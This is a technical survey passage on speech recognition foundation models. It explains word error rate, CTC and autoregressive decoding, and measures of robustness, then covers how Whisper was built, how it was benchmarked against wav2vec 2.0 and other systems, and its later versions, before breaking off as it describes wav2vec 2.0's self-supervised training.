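# Speech foundation models: scale, generality and claims of robustness

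## How speech recognition is measured and what robustness means

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text. Dictation software, video captions and voice assistants depend on it. Until about 2020, researchers mostly trained a recogniser on one collection of transcribed recordings and tested it on other recordings from the same collection. A speech foundation model is a large neural network trained on far more audio, from tens of thousands of hours to millions, and meant for reuse across many languages, recording conditions or tasks. Well-known examples are OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and SeamlessM4T. Their developers disagree about whether a model should learn from transcribed web audio, untranscribed audio, or speech and text together. They all want robustness, meaning that a model keeps working on recordings unlike its training data.

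### From sound to text

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements, usually 16,000 per second. Most recognisers begin by converting it into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing the sound's energy at each frequency at each moment. Whisper, a typical example, takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound every 10 milliseconds and measures the energy of each slice in 80 frequency bands (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Thirty seconds of audio become 3,000 columns of 80 numbers.

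The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as the ear does. The lecture slides for *HG4052 · Speech Synthesis & Recognition* convert a frequency *f* in hertz to mels as m = 1127 ln(1 + f/700). The first 1,000 hertz span 1,000 mels, while 7,000 to 8,000 hertz spans fewer than 140, so the bands are closer together at low frequencies, where much of the difference between vowels lies. The log mel spectrogram records the logarithm of each band's energy, because perceived loudness is also roughly logarithmic.

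An encoder, the first part of the network, then turns the spectrogram into a shorter sequence of internal features, one for every 20 milliseconds of audio in Whisper. A decoder turns these features into text, and there are two main ways to do this.

The older one is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Training data pair a recording with its transcript but do not mark which instant goes with which letter. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, explains how CTC gets round this. At every time step the model outputs one label, either a letter or a special "blank". A fixed rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the need for blanks with the word "dinner": merging repeats alone would give "diner", whereas a blank between the two n's keeps them apart. Many label sequences collapse to the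 same word, so the probability of a transcript *Y* given audio *X* is a sum over all of them:

$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}_{X,Y}} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(a_t \mid X)$$

Here *A* is one sequence of labels that collapses to *Y*, and *a_t* is its label at time step *t*. With 100 time steps and a 50-letter transcript, there are nearly 10⁴⁰ such sequences. The training program avoids listing them all by merging any that have reached the same point in the transcript.

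The product in the formula treats each label as independent of the others, given the audio. Hannun's example is a speaker saying "triple A", which could be transcribed as "triple A" or "AAA". If the first letter is an A, the next is very probably another A, but a CTC model cannot use that fact. Developers therefore often add a separate language model, trained on text alone, that scores how plausible a string of words is. CTC output also cannot have more labels than the audio has time steps.

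An autoregressive decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a letter, a word or a piece of a word. Each choice depends on the audio and on everything written so far:

$$p(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, X)$$

This makes the decoder a language model conditioned on sound. It can use the start of a sentence to choose between "sails" and "sales". Jurafsky and Martin report that such recognisers are more accurate than CTC ones, though CTC suits live transcription better because it can emit letters as the audio arrives. The decoder's design does not tie the amount of text to the amount of speech, so it can hallucinate, producing fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the audio. The transducer, a compromise between the two designs, joins a CTC-style encoder to a small network that tracks the text so far.

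### Counting errors

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), then divides by the number of words N in the correct transcript:

$$\mathrm{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "the ship sails at nine tonight" and the recogniser writes "the ship sales at nine". It has made one substitution and one deletion in six words, so the word error rate (WER) is 2/6, or 33%. Lower is better. Insertions also count as errors, so WER can exceed 100%. If the speaker says only "yes" and the recogniser writes six words including "yes", the five insertions give a WER of 500%.

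Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation applied to characters. It suits languages such as Mandarin, which is written without spaces between words, and languages without settled spelling. It also penalizes near misses less. In a sentence of six words and thirty characters, "sales" for "sails" is an error in one word of six but only two characters of thirty.

Both measures count harmless differences as errors, such as "$100" against "one hundred dollars". Researchers therefore usually run both texts through a text normaliser first, a program that evens out spelling, punctuation and number formats. The choice of normaliser can greatly affect the score. Radford and colleagues found that theirs cut the WER by as much as half on some datasets, usually because of a quirk such as reference transcripts that put a space inside contractions.

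Six public collections of recordings come up often. The error rates below are the rough figures Jurafsky and Martin list for leading systems of 2023 and 2024.

| Collection | What it contains | Rough WER |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Volunteers reading audiobooks in English | 1.4% ("clean"), 2.6% ("other") |
| AMI | Work meetings in English | 11% |
| CORAAL | Interviews with African American speakers | 16.2% |
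| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties in real homes, distant microphones | 25.5% |
| Common Voice | Volunteers reading short texts, 133 languages | 39.8% (Vietnamese), 51.2% (Swahili) |
| FLEURS | Wikipedia sentences read aloud in 102 languages | 50% (Bengali) |

AMI comes in two versions, one recorded with headset microphones and a harder one recorded with a single distant microphone. LibriSpeech puts speakers in "clean" if an existing recogniser, trained on people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, had a low error rate on their audio, and in "other" if it did not. The field's most quoted test, LibriSpeech test-clean, therefore consists of speakers whom a machine could already transcribe fairly well.

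### The LibriSpeech puzzle

In 2015 a team at the Chinese company Baidu reported a recogniser that beat people on that test, with a WER of 5.3% on test-clean against 5.8% for humans (Amodei and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Speech 2*). For the human figure, two paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform transcribed each clip of about five seconds, replaying it as often as they liked, and the team kept the better attempt. The team suspected that general-purpose recognisers had "little room" left to improve on clearly recorded reading unless developers adapted them to the particular material.

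By 2021 the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech's test-clean set had fallen to 1.4%, about a quarter of the human rate. But on other recordings, models trained on LibriSpeech still made far more errors than people did.

Radford and colleagues suspect that the human and machine scores measured different abilities. The human transcribers came to LibriSpeech without practice, while a model trained on its 960 hours of audiobooks had already learned from similar recordings. This explanation fits the later record-holders better than the *Deep Speech 2* system, which was trained on about 12,000 hours of English. *Deep Speech 2* also never claimed that its system matched people in general. On clips recorded in buses, cafés and streets, the system got 21.8% of words wrong, against 11.8% for the human transcribers. The transcribers were also clearly ahead on every group of accents tested except Indian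 English, where the two were nearly level.

Amodei and colleagues guessed that the variety of speakers, rooms and microphones in the training data mattered as much as the number of hours, but they lacked the labels to check.

### Training on one collection or on many

Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, ran something close to that check at Facebook. They trained the same 270-million-parameter CTC network separately on each of five English collections: LibriSpeech, Common Voice, the *Wall Street Journal* readings, TED talks (TED-LIUM) and telephone calls (Switchboard and Fisher). They also trained it on all five together, about 4,500 hours. They tested every version on every test set, including two from sources not used for training, CHiME-6 and a private set of social media videos. The figures here are WERs without a separate language model.

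| Test | Trained on LibriSpeech only | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| TED talks | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Common Voice | 29.9% | 13.2% |
| Switchboard calls | 27.6% | 5.8% |
| Videos, cleanest subset | 28.5% | 16.0% |
| Videos, hardest subset | 50.3% | 32.9% |
| CHiME-6 | 79.6% | 56.9% |

The extra data barely changed the error on test-clean but cut the error on telephone calls by nearly four fifths. Results on test-clean alone would have made the extra data seem almost worthless.

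Some of the gain must come from more audio rather than more varied audio, and Likhomanenko and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate. But the amount of audio alone does not explain the pattern. The model trained on 452 hours of TED talks got 24.1% of words wrong on the cleanest videos, better than the LibriSpeech model with twice the data, and the model trained on 693 hours of Common Voice got 65.4% wrong. Of the public tests, TED talks best predicted performance on the videos (r² = 0.9). In a regression using all the tests together, test-clean received no weight, though the regression included only six models.

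The combined model came within a few points of one trained on 5,000 hours of the videos themselves. Fine-tuning (further training of the finished model) on one hour of video closed most of the remaining gap: 14.0% against 14.6% on the cleanest subset and 28.3% against 27.9% on the hardest.

*SpeechStew*, by Chan, Park and colleagues at Google (2021), took the same idea further. It combined seven collections, a little over 5,000 hours, into one training set without reweighting them, and trained transducer models with 100 million and one billion parameters. Compared with 100-million-parameter models each trained on one collection, the one trained on all seven cut the error rate from 26.1% to 9.0% on AMI headset recordings, from 28.2% to 1.3% on the *Wall Street Journal*, and from 2.1% to 2.0% on test-clean. The gains were largest for collections with little training audio of their own.

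These results are impressive, but they are weak evidence about unfamiliar audio because the training mixture included a matching training set for each test. It included no data from CHiME-6, a collection of dinner-party recordings. In this zero-shot test, the smaller model got 57.2% of words wrong, nearly the same as the Facebook model, which had a different architecture. After fine-tuning on CHiME-6's roughly 40 hours of training data, its error fell to 40.6%, compared with 66.7% for a network of the same size trained on those hours alone. Training on mixed collections gave the model a much better starting point for dinner-party speech, but it still could not transcribe that speech adequately without fine-tuning.

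The billion-parameter version, which was first trained on 60,000 hours of untranscribed audiobooks, did better than the small model on LibriSpeech and Common Voice but slightly worse on most of the other tests. On calls between family members, the error rose from 8.3% to 10.6%. Chan and colleagues suggest that the first stage of training may have biased the model towards audiobooks. It still did better than the small model on CHiME-6.

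### Overall, effective and relative robustness

The simplest way to score robustness is to average a model's error over many datasets. Radford and colleagues call this overall robustness. It is easy to interpret, but a model can improve its average just by recognising speech better everywhere, even if it handles distribution shift no better. Distribution shift is the systematic difference between the audio a model was trained on and the audio it is used on.

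The measure that tries to separate the two comes from image recognition. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted the accuracy of 78 standard image classifiers on a familiar test set against their accuracy on a shifted one. After a rescaling of the axes, the points fell close to a straight line, so a model's familiar score almost fixed its shifted score. Effective robustness is the distance above that line:

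$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the reference set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β is the line fitted to the baseline models. A model that falls exactly on this line gets zero.

Relative robustness is a plainer quantity. It compares a model *f′*, altered in the hope of making it robust, with the same model *f* before the alteration, on the shifted set only:

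$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

An invented example shows why both are necessary. Suppose that for recognisers trained only on LibriSpeech, the WER on a set of noisy recordings is 10 points plus five times the WER on test-clean. Model A is one of these recognisers, and models B and C are versions of A retrained in different ways. The last two columns are in percentage points and use 100 minus the WER as the accuracy.

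| Invented model | Test-clean WER | Noisy WER | Noisy WER the line predicts | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 20% | 0 | – |
| B | 4% | 18% | 30% | +12 | +2 |
| C | 10% | 45% | 60% | +15 | −25 |

B is worth having, but C is useless despite having the highest effective robustness. Its performance drops less than expected only because it was poor to begin with. Models like C exist. Taori and colleagues found that image classifiers hardened against deliberately altered pictures averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames, but minus 8.5 points of relative robustness. Across their 204 models, only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't help reliably. One network trained on 300 million images ended up slightly below the line.

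Radford and colleagues extended effective robustness to speech, with LibriSpeech as the reference set, and reported that Whisper far outperformed LibriSpeech-trained models with similar test-clean scores on other datasets. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to compare its own web-trained models with 11 LibriSpeech-trained ones. It measured performance under distribution shift by the average error on AMI's two versions, Common Voice, CHiME-6 and CORAAL. Its relative robustness is looser than the original definition, because the LibriSpeech-trained models are not versions of its own models trained without the web data.

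For image classification, Taori and colleagues chose shifted test sets whose labels people had carefully checked, so an ideal classifier should do about equally well on the original and shifted sets. In speech, even an ideal recognizer would do worse on a dinner party than on an audiobook, because some words at the party are unintelligible to any listener. The measured gap in accuracy also depends on the choice of reference set, and the audiobooks in LibriSpeech are unfamiliar audio too for a model that never trained on them.

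## Whisper and the case for training on transcribed web audio

OpenAI released Whisper as a free download in September 2022. Its developers wanted a recogniser that would work "out of the box" on almost any recording, and they thought the field's standard method could not produce one. Under that method, developers first trained a network on untranscribed audio, as much as a million hours of it by 2021, and then fine-tuned it on one transcribed collection, often LibriSpeech. Radford and colleagues skipped both steps and trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio that came with transcripts. They tested it zero-shot, on collections whose training recordings they had not used.

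### The argument against fine-tuning

An encoder trained only on audio cannot produce text until someone fine-tunes it on transcribed speech, however good its internal features are. Radford and colleagues note that fine-tuning takes skill, which limits who can use such a model. Their more serious objection is to what the network learns during fine-tuning.

A model trained on a single collection can lower its error there by learning patterns that hold nowhere else. In LibriSpeech these might be the phrasing of old novels or the steady pace of someone reading aloud. The test recordings share these patterns, so the test score improves too and developers get no warning of the problem. Radford and colleagues cite a case from image recognition. Fine-tuning a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy there by 9.2% but did not improve its average accuracy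 on seven other collections showing the same kinds of object.

"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" argues that human scores on LibriSpeech should be compared with those of a machine equally new to the test, since the transcribers had not practiced on it. If this is right, a broadly trained model should behave more like a person than like a LibriSpeech specialist, with an ordinary score on LibriSpeech but much better scores than the specialist on other datasets.

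Such a model needs a lot of varied, transcribed audio. The Facebook and Google experiments with mixed collections had already produced more robust recognisers, but Google's mixture had only 5,140 hours. Two other groups had reached 10,000 and 30,000 hours by using unchecked transcripts, a practice known as weak supervision. Radford and colleagues expected that trading quality for quantity would continue to help at more than twenty times the size of the larger of these collections. In computer vision, very large, loosely labelled image collections had already made classifiers more robust.

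### Collecting and cleaning the audio

A speech recogniser benefits from training on recordings with a variety of rooms, microphones and voices, but not from transcripts of varied quality, because it learns the errors in them. Whisper's developers therefore put most of their effort into filtering the transcripts.

The Whisper team first removed transcripts produced by other speech recognisers, because earlier work on translation had found that mixing human and machine-made text in the training data could make a model much worse. Machine-made transcripts could be identified mostly by their typography. Many recognisers left out commas altogether, or produced text entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case, which people hardly ever do. Simple rules could catch these cases.

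The developers then used one program to identify the language spoken in each recording and another to identify the language of its transcript. They kept a pair as a transcription example if the languages matched, and as an example of translation into English if only the transcript was in English. They discarded all other mismatches, along with near-duplicate transcripts. The finished dataset held 117,000 hours of transcribed speech in 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours of translation into English. The remaining 438,000 hours or so, nearly two thirds of the total, were English speech with English transcripts.

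The language check also made mistakes. Welsh seemed to have 9,000 hours of translation data, more than French, Spanish or Russian, yet Whisper translated Welsh poorly. The developers found that most of the "Welsh" was English audio with English captions. The check had misidentified the speech as Welsh, so the sorting rule classified the captions as translations.

The developers cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each with the words spoken in it. They kept a tenth of the segments without speech to teach the model to recognise when nobody was talking.

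After training a first model, Whisper's developers used it to find bad data by measuring how far its output differed from the transcripts in each source. A large difference could mean difficult audio or a faulty transcript, so people checked the sources by hand, starting with those that combined a high error rate with many hours of audio. They found transcripts that covered only part of the recording, transcripts out of sync with the audio, and machine-generated captions that the filtering rules had missed. The developers also removed overlaps with the TED-LIUM test set, which they thought was the most likely to have leaked into the training data.

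Web transcripts have quirks too, such as often naming the person speaking. Early versions of Whisper learned to do the same, but the names were plausible guesses and almost always wrong, because thirty seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking. The developers fixed this by briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without speaker names. The breadth of the training data had not prevented the error because the quirk was common across the whole web.

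OpenAI has never released the dataset. The European Open Source AI Index's *Whisper* entry lists its sources as not fully documented or available, so outsiders cannot check what audio Whisper was trained on.

### The network and its control tokens

Radford and colleagues chose a standard design so that they could credit any improvement to the data. Whisper is a Transformer, a network in which each position in a sequence can draw on information from the others. Two small layers first combine each column of the spectrogram with its neighbours. The second moves two columns at a time, which reduces the 3,000 columns of a 30-second segment to 1,500. The encoder then processes these positions through a stack of identical layers, and the autoregressive decoder has the same number of layers.

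| Version | Layers in each half | Numbers per position | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4 | 384 | 39 million |
| Base | 6 | 512 | 74 million |
| Small | 12 | 768 | 244 million |
| Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 769 million |
| Large | 32 | 1,280 | 1.55 billion |

The four smaller sizes also come in English-only versions. Training took about a million updates, each on 256 segments, which amounted to two or three passes through the data. With so few passes, the developers saw little danger of the model memorising it. They relied on the natural variety of web audio instead of distorting the recordings to make training harder, as many other developers do.

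One model handles transcription, translation, language identification and speech detection. Special tokens tell it which of these to do. Suppose a user wants an English translation of a French recording. The decoder's sequence runs as follows:

1. A marker opens the transcript.
2. A second marker gives the language, here French. There are 99 of these. If the segment contains no speech, the model should produce a "no speech" marker instead.
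3. A third marker selects the task, either transcription in the original language or translation into English.
4. An optional marker switches off timestamps.
5. The text follows. With timestamps on, a start time precedes each phrase and an end time follows it, both rounded to the nearest 20 milliseconds.
6. A final marker closes the transcript.

In half of the training examples, the developers also placed the preceding part of the transcript before the opening marker. This earlier text gave the model context, such as how to spell a name that had already come up. They did not train the model to predict it.

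The timestamps also make it possible to transcribe long recordings. Whisper accepts only 30 seconds of audio at once, so the surrounding program transcribes one window and starts the next at the last timestamp the model predicted. A wrong timestamp can therefore cause errors in the next window, and OpenAI added several safeguards against this and other decoding failures.

### Equal on LibriSpeech, far apart elsewhere

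To test their argument, Radford and colleagues chose a LibriSpeech-trained model that matched Whisper's score on test-clean. It was a large version of wav2vec 2.0, Meta's model that learns first from untranscribed audio. Both it and Whisper large-v2, an improved version of the largest Whisper model, got 2.7% of words wrong on test-clean. The researchers then compared the two models on thirteen other English test sets.

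| Test | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper large-v2 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 6.2% | 5.2% | 16.1% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 7.7% | 3.9% | 49.4% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% | 61.9% |
| Common Voice | 29.9% | 9.0% | 69.9% |
| Switchboard calls | 28.3% | 13.8% | 51.2% |
| CORAAL interviews | 35.6% | 16.2% | 54.5% |
| CHiME-6 | 65.8% | 25.5% | 61.2% |
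| AMI, distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| Average of all thirteen other sets | 29.3% | 12.8% | 55.2% |

The published 55.2% is an average of percentages. For each test set *d*, Radford and colleagues worked out what share of the wav2vec 2.0 errors Whisper removed, and then took the mean of the thirteen shares:

$$\frac{1}{13}\sum_{d=1}^{13}\frac{\mathrm{WER}_d^{\text{wav2vec}}-\mathrm{WER}_d^{\text{Whisper}}}{\mathrm{WER}_d^{\text{wav2vec}}}=55.2\%$$

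Comparing the two average error rates, 12.8% and 29.3%, gives a reduction of about 56% instead. The two methods give similar results here, but they can differ. Averaging the percentage reductions across datasets gives the *Wall Street Journal* set, where Whisper made about 4 fewer errors per hundred words, nearly as much influence as CHiME-6, where it made 40 fewer.

The gain on LibriSpeech test-other is by far the smallest, which fits the argument well. The set contains harder audiobook recordings from the collection on which wav2vec 2.0 had trained, so the specialist model was still being tested on a familiar kind of data. Without that set, the mean reduction would be about 58%.

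Greater size does not explain the result. In Radford and colleagues' full results, the smallest English-only Whisper, with 39 million parameters, gets 5.6% of words wrong on LibriSpeech test-clean, while the best LibriSpeech-trained model, another version of wav2vec 2.0, gets 1.8% wrong. Yet across the other thirteen sets, the small Whisper averages 21.3% and the wav2vec 2.0 model 23.0%. A developer who chose between them by LibriSpeech score would have picked the model with the higher average error on the other sets.

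The prediction about people also held up, but the evidence is thin because Radford and colleagues compared the models with only one human transcriber. The LibriSpeech-trained models matched or beat this person on clean LibriSpeech recordings but made about twice as many errors as the person on other datasets. The trend across the Whisper models passed through the uncertainty range for the person's scores.

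However, Whisper differed from wav2vec 2.0 in more than the breadth of its training audio. It was trained on roughly 700 times as many hours of transcribed speech as LibriSpeech provides, and its decoder acts as a language model, whereas the wav2vec 2.0 model ran without one. Radford and colleagues suspect that the decoder accounts for part of Whisper's robustness but say they cannot tell how much. Whisper's advantage also depends on which model it is compared with. An NVIDIA model trained on a mixture of existing collections averages a 12.0% word error rate on the same thirteen test sets, slightly better than Whisper, though such mixtures can include training recordings that match the tests.

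Whisper did better against NVIDIA's model on long recordings, with a lower error rate on all seven test sets and an average of 10.1% to NVIDIA's 13.8%. The relative gap was widest on clips from *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*, which are full of unusual words and names. Whisper's error rate there was 5.1% and NVIDIA's was 9.8%. Whisper also beat four commercial transcription services, run with their default settings in September 2022, on most of the seven sets.

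Ngo and colleagues have since repeated the experiment with data that other researchers can inspect. They gathered 3 million hours of English web audio with transcripts, filtered it down to 1 million, and trained Whisper's architecture on it. Their largest model, trained on a 680,000-hour portion, averaged a word error rate of 12.6% on fourteen short-recording test sets, against 12.2% for the first large Whisper. On long recordings the gap was wider, at 11.5% against 10.4%. Since a different team came close to Whisper's results with different data and its own training code, those results are unlikely to have depended on an undisclosed ingredient.

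### Other languages and translation

Zero-shot testing was harder outside English, where Whisper had far less training data and competing models had been fine-tuned on the test collections. On Multilingual LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks in several European languages, Whisper got 7.3% of words wrong, compared with 10.9% for XLS-R, a multilingual successor to wav2vec 2.0, and 9.7% for Google's mSLAM. Radford and colleagues warn that differences in text clean-up make the comparison inexact.

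On speeches from the European Parliament (VoxPopuli), Whisper had a word error rate of 13.6%, compared with 10.6% for XLS-R and 8.1% for Google's Maestro. Whisper's developers say this is probably because the other models had learned from VoxPopuli audio before fine-tuning, and because VoxPopuli supplies about ten times as much transcribed speech per language as the 10 hours in the audiobook collection. So the method that Radford and colleagues criticise still worked better for material with plenty of matching transcripts. They expected fine-tuning to improve Whisper in such cases.

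Translation into English showed a similar split. On CoVoST 2, a test covering 21 languages, Whisper scored 29.1 BLEU (higher is better) against 25.2 for Maestro. Whisper led by 25.2 to 18.4 on the languages with the least data, but Maestro led by 38.2 to 36.2 on those with the most. Whisper had trained on 68,000 hours of noisy translation data for these languages, compared with the 861 hours in CoVoST 2's own training set.

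Whisper was weaker at identifying languages, with 64.5% accuracy on FLEURS recordings compared with 77.7% for mSLAM. Whisper's training data contained nothing in 20 of the 102 FLEURS languages, which capped its score at 80.4%. On the other 82 languages, it was right 80.3% of the time.

### Added noise

Radford and colleagues also tested Whisper on deliberately spoiled recordings. They took LibriSpeech test-clean and mixed in either white noise, a steady hiss, or the background sound of a crowded pub. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) expresses how strong the speech is relative to the noise, in decibels:

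$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

*P* stands for power. At 40 decibels (dB) the speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise, which a listener would barely notice. At 10 dB it has ten times the power, and at 0 dB the two have equal power.

The developers compared Whisper with fourteen other models. Twelve were trained on LibriSpeech at some stage, and the other two were NVIDIA models trained on a mixture that included it. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, which is nearly clean audio, many of them beat Whisper, and the NVIDIA models did best. As the pub noise grew louder, the others lost accuracy faster than Whisper. The model in second place at 40 dB, fine-tuned on LibriSpeech alone, lost accuracy even faster than the NVIDIA models. Below 10 dB, Whisper made fewer errors than any of them.

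Whisper outperformed the comparison models in heavy noise even though the test speech was more familiar to them. Its training did not include artificially added noise, which suggests that it learned to handle noise from ordinary web recordings. But adding noise to an audiobook only partly reproduces the conditions of a pub, because the reader sits close to a microphone in a quiet room, with no echo and no need to shout over anyone.

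### Comparison with professional transcribers

Some errors are unavoidable because a word is inaudible or the reference transcript is wrong. To estimate how much improvement was still possible, Radford and colleagues sent 25 recordings to five professional transcription services. The recordings included scripted and unscripted broadcasts, telephone and internet calls, and meetings. Four services used only human transcribers, and one gave its transcribers computer assistance.

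The computer-assisted service had the lowest error rate, 1.15 percentage points below Whisper's. The purely human services had error rates only a fraction of a point below Whisper's. Radford and colleagues conclude that Whisper's English transcription is "very close to human-level accuracy".

This is a tougher benchmark than the *Deep Speech 2* test, which used paid online workers, and the material is far more varied than audiobooks. Still, 25 recordings are too few to show whether a difference of a fraction of a percentage point is real, and they cannot represent every accent or setting. The kinds of errors can also differ even when the number is similar. Whisper's developers describe many of its remaining mistakes as "decidedly non-human", including endless repetition and text unrelated to the audio.

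### Later versions

OpenAI has released three more large models since the original. Ngo and colleagues tested all four on the same English sets. Their short-recording average includes LibriSpeech test-clean, so it is a little lower than the thirteen-set average above.

| Version | Release | Main change | Short recordings | Long recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v1 | September 2022 | – | 12.2% | 10.4% |
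| large-v2 | December 2022 | Longer training | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| large-v3 | November 2023 | About seven times as much audio | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| large-v3-turbo | September 2024 | Much smaller decoder | 12.1% | 9.7% |

The developers trained large-v2 for 2.5 times as many passes through the data and added techniques that discourage memorising, such as hiding patches of the spectrogram.

The training data changed most with large-v3. According to OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3* model card, the training set contained 1 million hours of audio with web transcripts and 4 million hours with pseudo-labels, which are machine-made transcripts, in this case from large-v2. Large-v3 also uses spectrograms with 128 frequency bands instead of 80 and adds a language token for Cantonese.

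Four fifths of the new training audio had machine-made transcripts, the kind of text that the original developers had worked hard to remove. The new transcripts came from one good model that wrote punctuation and capitals, whereas the old ones came from assorted recognisers, many of them poor. But a model trained on pseudo-labels also learns their mistakes, and it gets the least help with recordings that the earlier model could not transcribe.

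OpenAI reports that large-v3 makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages. In Ngo and colleagues' results, the average English error rate fell by only about 3%. It dropped from 2.7% to 2.0% on LibriSpeech test-clean, the field's most popular test, and from 17.6% to 14.0% on calls between family members. But it rose on three less familiar sets, from 16.2% to 18.7% on CORAAL's interviews with African American speakers, from 25.5% to 26.8% on CHiME-6, and from 7.3% to 9.5% on English speeches in the European Parliament.

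According to OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo* model card, turbo was made by cutting the large-v3 decoder from 32 layers to 4 and fine-tuning the resulting model. This made it much faster but slightly reduced quality. In English, quality fell by 0.4 points on short recordings and did not change on long ones. These results suggest that robust English transcription does not need a large decoder, at least once the encoder has finished training. They do not show whether Whisper could work without a decoder, because turbo still has one and its encoder was originally trained alongside the full-sized decoder.

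### Whisper in 2026

Newer recognisers have overtaken Whisper in accuracy. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks 86 models on shared test sets, with results up to 27 March 2026. The figures below are average WERs. The multilingual test covers German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

| Model | Short English | Long English | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% | 4.81% |
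| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 7.83% | 11.0% | – |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% | 3.83% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% | 2.67% |

Cohere's model, which anyone can download, leads on short English recordings. ElevenLabs' commercial service leads on long English recordings and on the multilingual test. Whisper large-v3 trails Cohere's model by 2 points on short English recordings, 1.5 on long ones and 1 on the multilingual test. It is also slow by current standards. On the same hardware, it transcribes about 146 hours of audio per hour of computing, while NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT model transcribes about 3,400, with a lower error rate on short English recordings.

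These rankings do not directly test the argument for zero-shot robustness, because the leaderboard does not separate models that are new to the test collections from models trained on matching recordings. Srivastav and colleagues also say they cannot fully rule out that some models trained on the test recordings themselves.

Many newer models also build on Whisper, and about a third of the open models on the leaderboard use its encoder or the encoder's design. Several of these beat the original on short English recordings. CrisperWhisper, a fine-tuned version from Nyra Health, has an error rate of 6.67%, and Mistral's Voxtral Small, which joins a fine-tuned Whisper encoder to a large language model, has 6.62%. Voxtral Small also has the lowest multilingual error rate of the open models listed, at 3.70%. Broad training on web transcripts has turned out to be both an alternative to fine-tuning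 and a good starting point for it.

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced two successors to Whisper, GPT-Transcribe for finished recordings and GPT-Live-Transcribe for live speech. *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports OpenAI's own comparison of GPT-Transcribe with whisper-1, the version of Whisper that OpenAI runs as a paid online service. GPT-Transcribe had an error rate of 19.27% on Common Voice in 22 languages, compared with 40.37% for whisper-1, and 8.98% on real-world recordings in nine languages, compared with 15.21%.

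The successors do not cover everything Whisper does. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) advised customers who needed ready-made subtitle files to keep whisper-1. A month later, OpenAI announced that it would shut down whisper-1 on 26 February 2027. The downloadable models have a permissive open-source licence, so people who run Whisper on their own computers can keep using it.

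## wav2vec 2.0 and the case for learning from unlabelled audio

Whisper's web transcripts covered fewer than 100 languages. People speak about 7,000, and most of these have little transcribed audio online, such as captioned lectures or subtitled films. Some have no standard spelling. Researchers at Meta and Google have argued that a general recogniser must therefore learn mostly from audio without transcripts, and use a small transcribed set only for the last step of training.

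The argument for unlabelled audio is that it contains most of what a speech recogniser must learn: which differences in sound matter, which sounds tend to follow which, and how one vowel varies between speakers and rooms. Transcripts add the link between sounds and letters, which is much less to learn. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, point out that infants learn the sound patterns without transcripts. The approach may also matter for the survival of languages. Many could disappear by the end of the century, and Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, warn that technology that ignores them may speed this up.

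### How wav2vec 2.0 learns

wav2vec 2.0 learns by self-supervised pre-training: the training program hides parts of a recording and the network works out what belongs there.

1. **Features.** The network takes in the raw waveform, not a spectrogram. Seven convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the signal, produce one vector *z* for every 20 milliseconds of audio.
2. **Masking.** The program picks 6.5% of these time steps at random and blanks out a run of ten steps from each. The runs overlap, so about half the recording disappears, in gaps averaging 0.3 seconds. That is roughly three speech sounds.
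3. **Context.** A Transformer processes the sequence, gaps included, and produces a vector *c* for each step that draws on the whole recording.
4. **Quantised targets.** A separate module converts the original, unmasked *z* into an entry from a finite inventory. It chooses one of 320 entries from each of two codebooks and combines them into a vector *q*. This allows 102,400 combinations. The network learns the codebooks during the same training.
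5. **The test.** At each hidden step, the network must pick out the true *q* from 101 candidates. The other 100, called distractors, come from other hidden steps in the same recording.

The contrastive loss scores each choice:

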